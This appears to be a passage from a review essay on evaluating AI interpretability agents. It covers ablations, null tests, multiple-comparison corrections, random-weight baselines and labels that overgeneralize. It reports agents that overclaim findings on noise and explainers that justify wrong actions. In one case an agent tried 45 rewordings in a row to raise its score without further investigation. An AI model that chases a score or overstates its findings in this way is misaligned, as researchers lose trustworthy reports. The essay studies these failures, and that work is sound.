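The MLP in layer 31 looks most like the place where the model writes its answer, but the model hardly needs it. Its output gives the correct answer an average score of 15.67, but it also gives about 14.5 to sums of only two of the numbers and about 15 to each number alone, so it seems to promote numbers in general. The MLP in layer 20 shows almost no sign of the answer, yet removing it reduces the model's accuracy by a quarter.

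Three people rated the role descriptions that HYVE produced for the ten components. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight were correct, two were partly correct and none were wrong. With GPT-5.4, six were correct, three partly correct and one wrong. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one was correct, two partly correct and seven wrong, although Gemini had the highest description score of all four models on the main benchmark. Khan and colleagues report that Gemini often treated logit-lens signals, or the positions a head attends to, as causes. The four decoys can't account for all seven errors, and at least two of the errors concern heads that carry the numbers.

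HYVE requires an intervention whichever model runs it, so these errors got past a step meant to catch them. The interventions may have failed to run, tested something else, or failed to change the agent's conclusion, and the ratings alone can't show which. Ten components of one circuit are too few to rank the models in general, but they do show that a good score on small planted circuits does not automatically carry over to a naturally trained model, where misleading signals are more common.

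### Wrong causes after real interventions

Removing components one at a time can also mislead an agent. In the addition circuit, three heads can carry the third number. Removing only the main head lowers accuracy from 1.000 to 0.747. Removing only the second leaves accuracy at 0.980, so that head appears to play no role. But removing both lowers accuracy to 0.414, and removing all three lowers it to 0.121. The second and third heads are backups, which a test that removes one head at a time will miss.

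Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the last of these heads well. It saw that the head attended to the third number and hypothesized that the head was a main carrier, but rejected this when ablating the head caused no drop. It then proposed that the head was a backup that mattered only when the other two were absent, ablated all three together, and found the further drop it had predicted. An agent that had stopped after the first ablation might have reported that the head does nothing, which would also have been an overclaim.

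Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both whether a component is sufficient for a behavior, by restoring its activity in a disrupted run, and whether it is necessary, by disrupting it in an intact run.

An agent can also run suitable interventions and draw the wrong conclusion from them. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated gene networks, which differ from neural networks but allow the same kinds of experiment. Each network has 20 genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent raises, lowers or blocks genes and watches three visible traits. It then names the fault before proposing a repair. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each repaired all 20 networks of medium difficulty, but Opus named the right fault in only 55% of them and Sonnet in 35%.

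An interpretability agent can switch on a feature and get the behavior it expected even if its explanation of what normally causes that behavior is wrong. Similarly, a repair can succeed without a correct diagnosis, because a change further down the chain may compensate for the fault.

The agents rarely lacked evidence. In 53 of the 60 networks that Gogleva and colleagues built, the available experiments were enough to identify the true fault. In some sessions, a rival explanation fitted the first symptoms but an experiment could rule it out. The agent ran at least one such experiment before its diagnosis in 91% of these sessions, but the diagnosis was right in only 30% of the sessions that contained this evidence. One agent tested gene G008 in three ways, and every result pointed away from it. Fourteen experiments later, the agent named G008 as the cause anyway, though its repair worked.

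To locate the failure, the researchers gave seven models the full log of a session and had them choose between two rival causes. When the researchers also supplied what each cause predicted for every experiment, the models recognized the decisive evidence and picked the right cause in 88% to 100% of cases. When the models had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%.

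HYVE's validation prompt asks the agent which result to expect if its hypothesis is correct, but not what a rival hypothesis would predict. In the spam example, that second question might have exposed the problem at once, because we would expect the same drop in performance if the layer processed each word separately. Adding the question would be easy, but the results from the gene networks suggest that models would often answer it wrongly.

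In the gene networks, agents correctly named the responsible gene in 71% of sessions when they had pushed it both up and down, against 4% when they had pushed it in only one direction. Gogleva and colleagues caution that the extra test may not explain the difference, because agents that already suspected the right gene may have tested it more thoroughly.

### Whether strong models need the test

One could argue that strong models don't need such testing, since their first hypotheses nearly always follow from what they observed. HYVE's scores without its validation stage partly support this argument. Each pair in the table gives the full agent's score first, then its score without validation.

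| Model | Role tags | Descriptions | Overall task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.63 / 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.51 | 0.75 / 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 / 0.69 | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.83 / 0.69 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.24 |

Tagging every component as a mapper would get 44% of the tags right, so even the untested hypotheses contain real information. Validation adds a few points for Claude and Gemini, and more on the overall task, but almost nothing for GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3-Coder. GPT-5.4 loses three points on the overall task, which is less than the four-point standard deviation across repeated runs of the full agent on 31 of the tasks. The difference between the models makes sense, given that half of GPT-5.4's code crashed and Qwen-3-Coder's plans seldom tested the hypothesis. These small gains reflect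 only the tests that the agents managed to run, and better tests might well have added more.

A bigger problem with the reply is that a grounded hypothesis can be false. The three proprietary models wrote grounded hypotheses for 16 of 17 components, but their descriptions across the benchmark averaged no more than 0.59 out of 1. In the addition circuit, "the MLP in layer 31 writes the answer" follows naturally from the logit-lens reading, and a fair rater would probably call it grounded. Claude's first hypothesis about the backup head was also a sensible inference from where the head attends. Only an intervention could show that either was wrong, so grounding in observations is weak protection against false claims about causes, even when the model is strong.

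Average scores also understate how useful a test is to the reader. Someone with 163 descriptions, many of them partly wrong, needs to know which ones to rely on. Khan and colleagues found that the models that left fewer components unresolved tended to write better explanations. With only four models, this is weak evidence that a failed validation indicates a bad description. Comparing resolved and unresolved components within each model would test this more directly.

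## Explanations of noise

Every component in Khan and colleagues' benchmark has a function, so their results can't show what an agent writes when there is nothing to find. A null test can show this, because the evaluator gives the agent data with no structure and checks whether it still reports a finding.

For example, an evaluator could shuffle the fruit neuron's twelve readings among the twelve recipe lines. Six lines would still have high readings, but chance alone would decide which six. Those six would still have things in common. If six of the twelve lines mention a pan, the probability that at least five of them have high readings is 37/924, or about 4%. That is low, but recipes also mention ovens, numbers, units and verbs, and an agent that checks enough of these properties will probably find one that fits the shuffled readings.

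The agent should report that none of the properties it checked predicts the neuron's activity in the shuffled readings, and it should list those properties. It should not conclude that the neuron has no function, because it can't tell from twelve readings whether the neuron does nothing or responds to something that recipes don't mention, such as dog breeds.

An agent that always answers "nothing found" would pass every null test. The evaluator therefore also has to include components with a real function and count how many the agent misses.

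### How searching produces findings

Suppose an agent tests 20 candidate patterns, none of them real, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one pattern passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. Patterns that overlap, such as "mentions a pan" and "mentions frying", tend to pass or fail together, which lowers the figure.

Twenty is a realistic number of candidate explanations for one component. The agent built by Haklay and colleagues proposes three to five hypotheses per round and averages 4.5 rounds, which gives roughly 14 to 22 hypotheses per component, although many refine earlier ones. False findings also accumulate as more components are tested. In a dictionary of 16,000 features, testing each feature once at the 5% level would produce about 800 false findings if none of the features had the tested property.

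The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a pattern passes only if chance alone would produce a fit at least that good at most 0.25% of the time (0.05/20). This lowers the probability of at least one false finding from 64% to just under 5%, but it also makes real patterns harder to detect. If the test statistic is normally distributed, a pattern strong enough to pass the 5% threshold 80% of the time will pass the stricter one only about 41% of the time, unless the agent collects more data.

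The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni's rule. It ranks the results, starting with the one that luck is least likely to produce, and compares the first with a threshold of 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75% and so on. The agent accepts every result up to the last one that meets its threshold. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones at or below 5%. Someone who labels thousands of features and can tolerate a few wrong labels may prefer this procedure.

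Both corrections require the number of tests, which nobody knows when a language model does the testing. A model that reads 20 prompts with their activations may consider dozens of patterns before it writes one down. If the agent also leaves its failed tests out of the report, readers can't make either correction.

An agent can avoid this problem by writing down one pattern and then testing it on new prompts. A false pattern then has a 5% chance of passing, however many others the agent considered beforehand. The chance that some false pattern passes rises if the agent can go back and try again. HYVE, for example, may test three hypotheses per component. If all three were false and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be about 14%.

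### Research agents on data without a signal

*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) applied a null test to four financial research agents. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight candidate predictors, and reported whether it had found outperformance. When none of the predictors carried information about returns, all four agents reported outperformance more often than a conventional statistical test did. Searching across several predictors could explain part of the excess, because eight independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false finding 34% of the time.

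An agent that accepts weak evidence will also detect more of the real predictors, so a high detection rate alone proves little. The researchers therefore matched the agents' false-positive rates to that of the conventional test before comparing detection. None of the three commercial agents clearly outperformed the test, and the fourth agent, which ran on a model with public weights, detected fewer real predictors. In a second experiment, the researchers added one sentence specifying a 5% significance level, and the commercial agents made fewer false claims but also missed more real predictors. The added sentence evidently made them stricter, which does not mean they got better at telling signal from noise.

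*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) examined why agents answer "yes" to research questions when the data contain no relationship. In the vast majority of cases, the agent misunderstood statistical significance, or tried several statistical models and chose the most significant result (the kind of search that produces the 64%), or both. When asked in one run whether having children reduces extramarital affairs, the agent gave a strong yes, with a score of 80, and wrote that the data provided evidence for it.

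Neither of these projects involved neural networks. A financial researcher cannot rerun the last 700 months, but an interpretability agent can write new prompts and measure the component again within minutes. The agent should therefore be able to catch false findings that come from luck alone more easily, provided it tests its pattern on new prompts and accepts a negative result.

### Scrambled results from a known circuit

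In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues reported an experiment that comes close to a null test for interpretability agents. They used the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, whose 18 attention heads fall into six published groups. Whenever the agent called a tool, the program took the true result, made a randomly permuted copy of it, and returned a mixture of the two:

(1 − α) · original + α · permuted

For the logit lens, the permutation reassigns the probabilities to random tokens. For an attention pattern, it shuffles the head's attention weights, and for patching, it shuffles the changes in probability among the tokens. At α = 0 the agent receives the real results, and at α = 1 it receives only scrambled ones. The researchers tested α at 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, each with three random seeds. They did the same with their one-shot system, which also uses Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 then matched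 each explanation to one of the published descriptions, and the accuracy is the share of heads matched to the right group.

Both systems lost very little accuracy up to α = 0.7 and a great deal above it. A model that only recited the published findings would have scored as well at α = 1 as at α = 0. The small loss up to α = 0.7 is harder to interpret. Haklay and colleagues suggest that Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or recovered the real pattern despite the noise.

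Claude could have drawn on its memory of the published circuit. In its answer from memory, it named the original paper and put 16 of the 18 heads into their published groups. It correctly identified all three name mover heads and all four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. It omitted the two heads that work against the name movers and added two wrong heads to the group that detects repeated names. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. In the main experiment, most explanations did not use the original paper's vocabulary, but the one-shot system described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern, the published term.

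The noisy results still contained plenty of signal for a model without any such memory. Suppose the logit lens originally gives the recipient's name a probability of 0.9. At α = 0.7, the name's probability falls to 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and some random token receives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The random token comes first, but if each result is shuffled separately, it will be a different token for every prompt, while the recipient's name keeps appearing just below it. Ten prompts should be enough to notice this. Even at α = 0.9, the name would have a probability of 0.09 and would often still come second.

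This arithmetic makes the second explanation quite plausible, but it doesn't rule out the first, and Claude could have used both. Haklay and colleagues added noise only on the IOI task, the one task where they had direct evidence of recall. Repeating the experiment on planted circuits, which a model cannot have memorized, would help separate the explanations. Researchers could also give the agent the results for head 9.9 under the name of a different head. An agent that works from the results should still describe a name mover, while one that relies on memory should describe what the literature reports about the head it was told it is studying.

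Only the runs at α = 1 resemble a true null test, and even then the agent sees the example prompts and the name of the head. The scrambled results also contain striking values. If the logit lens originally gave one name a probability of 0.9, some arbitrary token now has 0.9, and an agent could easily invent an explanation for it. The agent should report that the results show no consistent role for the head.

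Haklay and colleagues plot the accuracy at this noise level for every seed but don't publish any of the explanations, so it is unknown whether the agent hedged. The accuracy scores don't show this either, because the judge had to match each explanation to one of the published descriptions, and "I found no consistent role" and a confident false story could each count as one wrong match.

The agent's instructions make it more likely to propose a role for a component that has no consistent one. They require a "unified hypothesis" that explains the component's role across most of the prompts, and they tell the agent to continue until it has a clear understanding of the component. They also tell it to avoid unsupported assumptions, and it could write "no consistent role" in the free text of its answer. The notes on the patching tool list "no causal influence" as one reading of a patch that changes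 nothing, but the requirements for the final answer call for the component's role and don't cover the case where the agent finds none. The prompt for the grouping step is stricter and requires Claude to assign every component to a cluster, which leaves no place for a head that the agent could not explain.

### Corrupted input

A language model may also write a fluent explanation when it should instead warn about the data. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) audits language models that explained the decisions of an energy-balancing agent. The agent, a statistical program, estimated electricity demand on the German grid every hour and adjusted generation. At each step, a language model received the agent's previous estimate, the new reading, the updated estimate, the forecast and the chosen action,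 and wrote one sentence explaining the action. The language models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model.

The researchers added 600 megawatts (MW) to the demand readings for ten consecutive steps. This shifted the agent's estimate by up to 490 MW, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations from this period pointed out a discrepancy, questioned the reading or recommended a check. At one step the reading was 52,780 MW when the true demand was 52,180 MW, and GPT-4o described the agent's action as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick".

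The result of zero out of 30 is weaker evidence than it appears. The agent's ordinary error was about 403 MW, so a shift of 600 MW may not have stood out in the numbers the explainers received. The explainers saw one step at a time and were prompted to focus on practical implications and "not the math". Raval and colleagues did not try larger shifts or check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught this one, and they caution against treating the result as a general finding about what the models can do. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, so the result may not hold for the models of 2026. The explainers also ran no experiments, whereas an interpretability agent can repeat a measurement it doubts.

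The wording of the request may matter more than the models' age. The explainers had to say why the agent chose an action, which presupposes that the action made sense. In a second test, Raval and colleagues gave each model 20 actions that pointed in the wrong direction by the agent's own planning criterion. The models justified 80% to 95% of them. Raval and colleagues regard these rates as upper bounds because the prompt encouraged agreement, and they did not test a neutral version. A request to describe a component's role similarly presupposes that the component has one.

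### Networks with random weights

An evaluator can also remove the structure from the network itself. In a well-known precedent from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and applied a standard analysis. The analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose signal seemed to track the emotional content of the photographs. According to *Go Figure* (2025), many readers have misunderstood the original publication's message, which the text repeats throughout, because the only figure shows the results before correction.

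*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the equivalent for neural networks as a complete analysis that returns an explanation even though the system is known to contain no relevant mechanism. To demonstrate this, the researchers replaced all the learned weights in BERT, an older language model, with random ones. They then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. Several correlations passed the 5% significance threshold. A correction for multiple tests should remove most or all of them, as it did for the salmon.

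A correction does not remove the other result in the same demonstration. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations, and it predicted the sentiment of reviews from the random network better than chance. This was not a sampling accident, because "terrible" and "wonderful" produce different activations even in a network that has learned nothing, and a probe can use the difference.

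The paper therefore recommends comparing a finding with the same analysis on many randomized networks rather than with chance. If T is a measure of how well the explanation fits, and B is the number of randomized networks, then

p = (1 + number of randomized networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 8 of 100 randomized networks do as well as the trained one, p is 9/101, or about 0.09, which is not significant at the 5% level. This comparison changes the conclusions about BERT. Probes for sentiment on the trained model beat guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomized copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the randomized copies only in the middle layers.

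Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested a pipeline in which a language model explains features in words. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using both the trained models and versions with random weights. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, write an explanation of each one. The same model then scored each explanation by using it to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of texts were the ones that activated the feature.

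In many settings, explanations of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks. In the largest model, the two sets of scores overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on one-layer transformers in which such scores did distinguish trained networks from random ones. A high average score for a large model is therefore not enough by itself to show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

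### Whether descriptions of a random network are false

One can object that a random network is not noise. Its input is real text, and its random layers pass much of the structure of that text along. Heap and colleagues raise this point themselves and illustrate it with a simple model. Suppose that an activation x is a combination of a few underlying features z plus some noise ε:

x = Dz + ε

where D is a matrix that gives each feature its direction. A layer with random weights W turns this into

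Wx = (WD)z + Wε

which has the same form as before. The same features are present in new directions, so a sparse autoencoder can still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps seemed to preserve the structure too, and perhaps even to sharpen it.

The objection is correct for descriptions of activity. If a feature in a random network is active on the token "Paris" and on little else, "activates on 'Paris'" is a true description. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which fits the expectation that those layers represent more abstract things. The average scores did not reflect this difference.

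The description becomes an overclaim when it implies that the network learned something or uses it. "Represents the concept of Paris" would be false of the random network, and so would "helps the model answer questions about France", because a network with random weights can't answer questions. An agent could often catch this by checking whether the network can perform the task. If it can't, no component has a role in performing it.

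Random weights are therefore a suitable null test for claims about learning and function. For a claim about what activates a feature, the evaluator has to break the link between the input text and the activations. Heap and colleagues did this in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token, such as "Paris", a new random input vector. The resulting features followed no consistent rule, but the pipeline still produced explanations of them. Only the scoring step revealed that these explanations were worthless, with scores close to chance.

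Many findings will lie between real learning and inherited structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example using place names in Pythia-160M. A probe on the vectors that represent the names before the first layer already accounts for about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. If the later layers have random weights, the figure falls to about 38% by the last layer. In the trained model it rises slightly, and by the final layers it is clearly higher than in the random version. An agent that reported "this layer encodes geography" from the probe alone would credit the layer with information that was mostly present before the first layer. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the trained layers preserve this information and make it somewhat easier to read out.

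## Generalizing beyond the inputs tested

A real pattern can hold in every test the agent runs and still fail elsewhere. Suppose the fruit agent tests twenty recipe lines that mention fruit, and the neuron fires on all of them. The agent might conclude that the neuron fires on fruit in recipes generally, that it also fires on fruit in other kinds of text, such as novels and news reports, or that other language models contain a similar neuron. The twenty lines are some evidence for the first conclusion, and a short calculation shows how much, but they are no direct evidence for the other two.

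### What twenty tests can rule out

Suppose the agent drew its twenty lines at random from a large collection of recipe lines that mention fruit. If the neuron fails to fire on a share p of the collection, the probability of twenty successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The largest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

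The neuron could therefore miss up to about one line in seven. If the agent considered every failure rate equally likely before testing, its best estimate after twenty successes would be lower, at 1/22, or about 4.5%. The upper limit falls slowly with more tests. The agent needs 59 successes without a failure to bring this limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

A similar calculation shows how easily an exception can escape notice. If the neuron ignores dried fruit, and dried fruit makes up 5% of the collection, the probability that twenty random lines contain none is

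0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. Even when the sample does include an exception, the agent has to notice it. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, gave GPT-4o random examples of what a hidden function did and asked it to describe the function. Its answers stopped improving after about ten examples, while a Bayesian algorithm kept improving as the number rose to 100. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones may make better use of long lists of results.

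### Prompts the agent chooses

Both calculations assume that the inputs are a random sample of those the claim covers. Interpretability agents usually write their own prompts, so the probability of missing the exception becomes (1 − q)²⁰, where q is the chance that a prompt written by the agent falls within the exception. If the agent mentions dried fruit in only one prompt out of 200, it will miss the exception about 90% of the time, and if it never thinks of dried fruit, it will miss the exception however many prompts it writes.

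The agent's prompts also tend to resemble one another. If twenty prompts follow one template, their results may carry little more information than a single result. The agent can stop whenever the results look convincing, so an unbroken run of successes is weaker evidence than it would be if the number of prompts had been fixed in advance.

The agent built by Haklay and colleagues varied its prompts, for instance by changing the verb. But all four prompts given as examples of its experimental designs introduce at least two parties and end just before a recipient would be named, so they provide little evidence about what the head does in other text.

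An agent can also make its tests stronger by choosing the inputs. If it suspects that dried fruit is an exception, five prompts about raisins and prunes will test that better than twenty random lines. But the success rate on those prompts doesn't estimate the success rate in recipes generally, so the agent needs targeted prompts to find exceptions and random ones to measure how often the rule holds.

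Language models do not reliably look for exceptions. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a psychology experiment from 1960. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. In each of up to 45 turns, it guesses the rule, proposes three new numbers, and learns whether they fit the hidden rule. The study tested eleven setups, counting three Qwen models once with and once without step-by-step reasoning. In all eleven, the model proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that broke it. GPT-4o tried about one triple that broke its guess for every four that fitted. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found the most rules, tried about two for every three. When prompts asked the models to consider opposites or the complement of their rule, the average success rate of the six setups with reasoning rose from 42% to 56%.

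As Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge, tests that fit the current guess are not always a mistake. The hidden rules in their game were generally broad, so a model whose guess was too narrow could keep getting "yes" without learning anything. The same would happen to an agent that thought a neuron fired only on citrus and tested only lemons and limes. But if the agent believes "fires on fruit" and the neuron responds to fruit only in recipes, a prompt about an orchard in a novel fits the guess and would expose the error. An agent therefore has to test unfamiliar inputs that its explanation excludes, in case the explanation is too narrow, and unfamiliar inputs that it includes, in case it is too broad.

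Choosing inputs seems to help a model reason. GPT-4o described hidden functions better when Geng and colleagues let it choose inputs than when it only read random examples. However, the data it collected were not generally more informative for the Bayesian algorithm, and a second copy of GPT-4o, given the same data without choosing them, did worse than the first. Much of the benefit apparently came from testing and revising guesses, so a better explanation does not imply that the agent covered more of the domain.

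### Local exceptions in FIND

A function with a planted exception can test whether an agent overgeneralizes. For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 functions and let language models call them on inputs the models chose. One function returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. For functions of this type, the researchers warned the agent in the prompt that the usual rule might not hold for some inputs, and reserved part of the answer for describing those inputs. The agent almost always missed the exception and described the altered function in nearly the same way as the unaltered one.

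Schwettmann and colleagues attribute this mainly to limited sampling, which is plausible for small exceptions. South America has 12 of the world's roughly 193 countries, so twenty random countries would include no South American ones about 28% of the time. The benchmark also has numeric functions with an altered interval, often only 5 to 20 units wide in a range of 256. Twenty random numbers would miss a 20-unit interval about 20% of the time and a 5-unit interval about 67% of the time.

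Other exceptions were much larger. One function returned "undefined" for every country in Asia, and another for every politician who was a man. Asia has about a quarter of the world's countries, so twenty random countries would almost certainly include one in Asia. An agent that missed this exception either tried very few countries or saw "undefined" and dismissed it, perhaps as a gap in the function's knowledge, even though it was evidence for a narrower claim. The summary results do not show which happened.

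In a published run, GPT-4 tested a function that responds to road transport. It got readings of about 0.98 for "car" and "bus", 0.13 for "train" and nearly zero for "airplane". It concluded that the function responds to "ground transportation vehicles", even though that category includes trains.

The scoring method also hid the missed exceptions. A second language model read the agent's description and picked the matching example from a set of three. Only two of the ten tests for each altered function came from the exception, so a description that ignored it could still pass the other eight. The altered functions scored slightly higher than the unaltered ones. When the researchers had GPT-4 compare descriptions directly, it judged "maps countries to capitals" to be highly similar to the same description with "except in South America" added.

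The agent using GPT-4, the strongest model tested, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. These figures are dated, since its sessions averaged about four exchanges with a function and later agents run more experiments. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of FIND on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how often current agents would miss the same exceptions.

### A rule from ten examples

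In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a rule holds beyond the examples it was inferred from. They trained copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Each input has ten fields, and the rule is a decision tree that checks one to four of them. GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the model's decisions and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to the 90 remaining inputs.

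The table gives the results for models not trained to explain their decisions. The third column is a calculation that assumes all branches of the tree are equally common. The last column gives the accuracy of a conventional program that searches for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and lets them vote.

| Fields in the rule | Branches | New inputs in a branch without an example | Accuracy of GPT-5.1's rule | Accuracy of tree search |
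|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1% | 94.4% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 6% | 83.9% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 26% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| 4 | 16 | 52% | 57.2% | 58.2% |

The inferred rule nearly always holds for new inputs when there is one field, but with four fields it does little better than always giving the more common answer, which would be right 50% to 60% of the time. The conventional program does only slightly better than GPT-5.1, even though it starts from the correct assumption that the rule is a decision tree. The main limit is therefore the ten examples, and a more capable model could not recover information they don't contain.

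Zhong and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 the output of several interpretability tools on the same ten inputs, but this helped only a little. The best tool, relevance patching, estimates how much each field contributes to a decision. For rules with four fields, it raised GPT-5.1's F1 score for naming the right fields from 34% to 57%, but accuracy on new inputs rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. A tree with four fields has 15 decision points, and knowing which fields matter does not reveal the threshold at each one. An agent could correctly report that a decision depends on mileage and price and still predict the wrong decision for most cars.

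The new inputs in Pando come from the same source as the examples, so these failures occur in the mildest of the three extensions. Pando scores only the rule's predictions, not whether GPT-5.1 presented the rule as tentative. A rule that fails on 43% of new inputs is an overclaim if the agent states it as a finding, but not if the agent offers it as one of many rules that fit ten examples. Zhong and colleagues note that random queries often miss informative branches of the deeper trees, and suggest that a next step is to let agents choose their own inputs.

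### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

The exceptions in FIND are artificial, but real neurons can have similarly arbitrary gaps. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found many in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, where they took 300 of GPT-4's best-scoring explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and tested them on new sentences. One neuron, labeled "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. A neuron labeled as responding to four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003".

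The neuron fired on 64% of the sentences where the explanation implied it would (the precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the sentences where the neuron fired (the recall). Low precision means that explanations are too broad, and low recall means that they are too narrow, so these explanations were often wrong in both directions. The percentages apply to sentences that the researchers selected or generated for the test, and ordinary text would have a different mix of cases.

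Huang and colleagues trace the high original scores to the same sampling problem as in the dried-fruit example. GPT-4's score for an explanation came from ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label reads "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that the five random texts include one is

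1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. The score will almost never reveal that half of the label is false.

Similar faults persist in newer pipelines. Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026) manually audited explanations from Delphi, a widely used open-source library for one-shot labeling. They examined the first 50 features from one sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer, and judged that 19 explanations (38%) failed. Seven, or 14% of the sample, were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the inputs that activate a feature when the feature was better explained by its effect on the model's next word. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. The auditors applied their own criteria to a small set of features, so these rates may not hold for other networks.

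They attribute the scope errors to Delphi's reliance on the strongest activations, which often appear to follow a clean pattern. The weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, look different and much noisier. A label based on the strongest activations therefore extends a pattern from a small, unusual part of the data to all of it.

To correct this, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent, also on Claude Haiku 4.5, that could sample weaker activations and write its own test sentences. In one run, its hypothesis was that a feature responded to recorded evidence and not to the word "video" in general. It tested this with sentences about music videos, which should not activate the feature if the hypothesis was right, and the results supported the narrower description. Across 27 features, however, the agent averaged 81.6% on automated scores of how well an explanation predicts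 activations, compared with 83.8% for Delphi. Each method had the best score on 13 features.

A more complete description can score lower, so the near tie does not show whether the agent got the scope right more often. A human expert wrote that one feature activates on parts of "so far", "thus far" and "to date". This description scored 59% on a test of predicting which texts activate the feature, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the extra qualifications make the scoring model's predictions less accurate. Human experts averaged only 67.6%, although they wrote their explanations to cover edge cases.

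The agent could see its scores while it worked, and its writing became more like Delphi's as its designers revised its instructions. In one run, it tried 45 rewordings in a row, without investigating further, to gain two percentage points. The auditors also found that its wrong hypotheses tended to be too specific, while Delphi's were vaguer and broader. Better tools for testing scope are of limited use if the score gives the agent little reason to use them.

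### From one kind of text to another

Testing even 10,000 random recipe lines would not show how the neuron behaves in novels.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that examples from a single dataset can mislead. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT's last layer from several datasets. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Any one of these lists would have supported a confident label. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

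The lists look coherent because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences form clusters, and each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along almost any direction, whether or not it corresponds to a neuron, therefore tend to come from one cluster and resemble one another. When Bolukbasi and colleagues replaced neurons with random directions, two annotators both saw a pattern in 82% of the lists, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern in the top examples from one dataset is thus weak evidence that the neuron represents a general concept.

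Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets as a remedy. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) relied partly on this remedy in its study of neurons that promote a particular next word, drawing each neuron's top prompts from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text. Results from two sources are also weak evidence for a claim about text in general.

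Human researchers also make this mistake. The "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M got its label in a study of the IOI task, where every prompt follows a narrow sentence pattern. On 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42%. Sampling uncertainty gives a range of about 34% to 50%, so a head that nearly always attends to the previous token would not produce this result by chance.

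The label has some support, because a head that distributed its attention arbitrarily would seldom attend most to the previous token, except in very short texts. "Often attends to the previous token" fits the wider data, and the original label may be accurate for the IOI sentences. But without a qualifier the label overclaims, because "previous-token head" sounds like a permanent property of the head.

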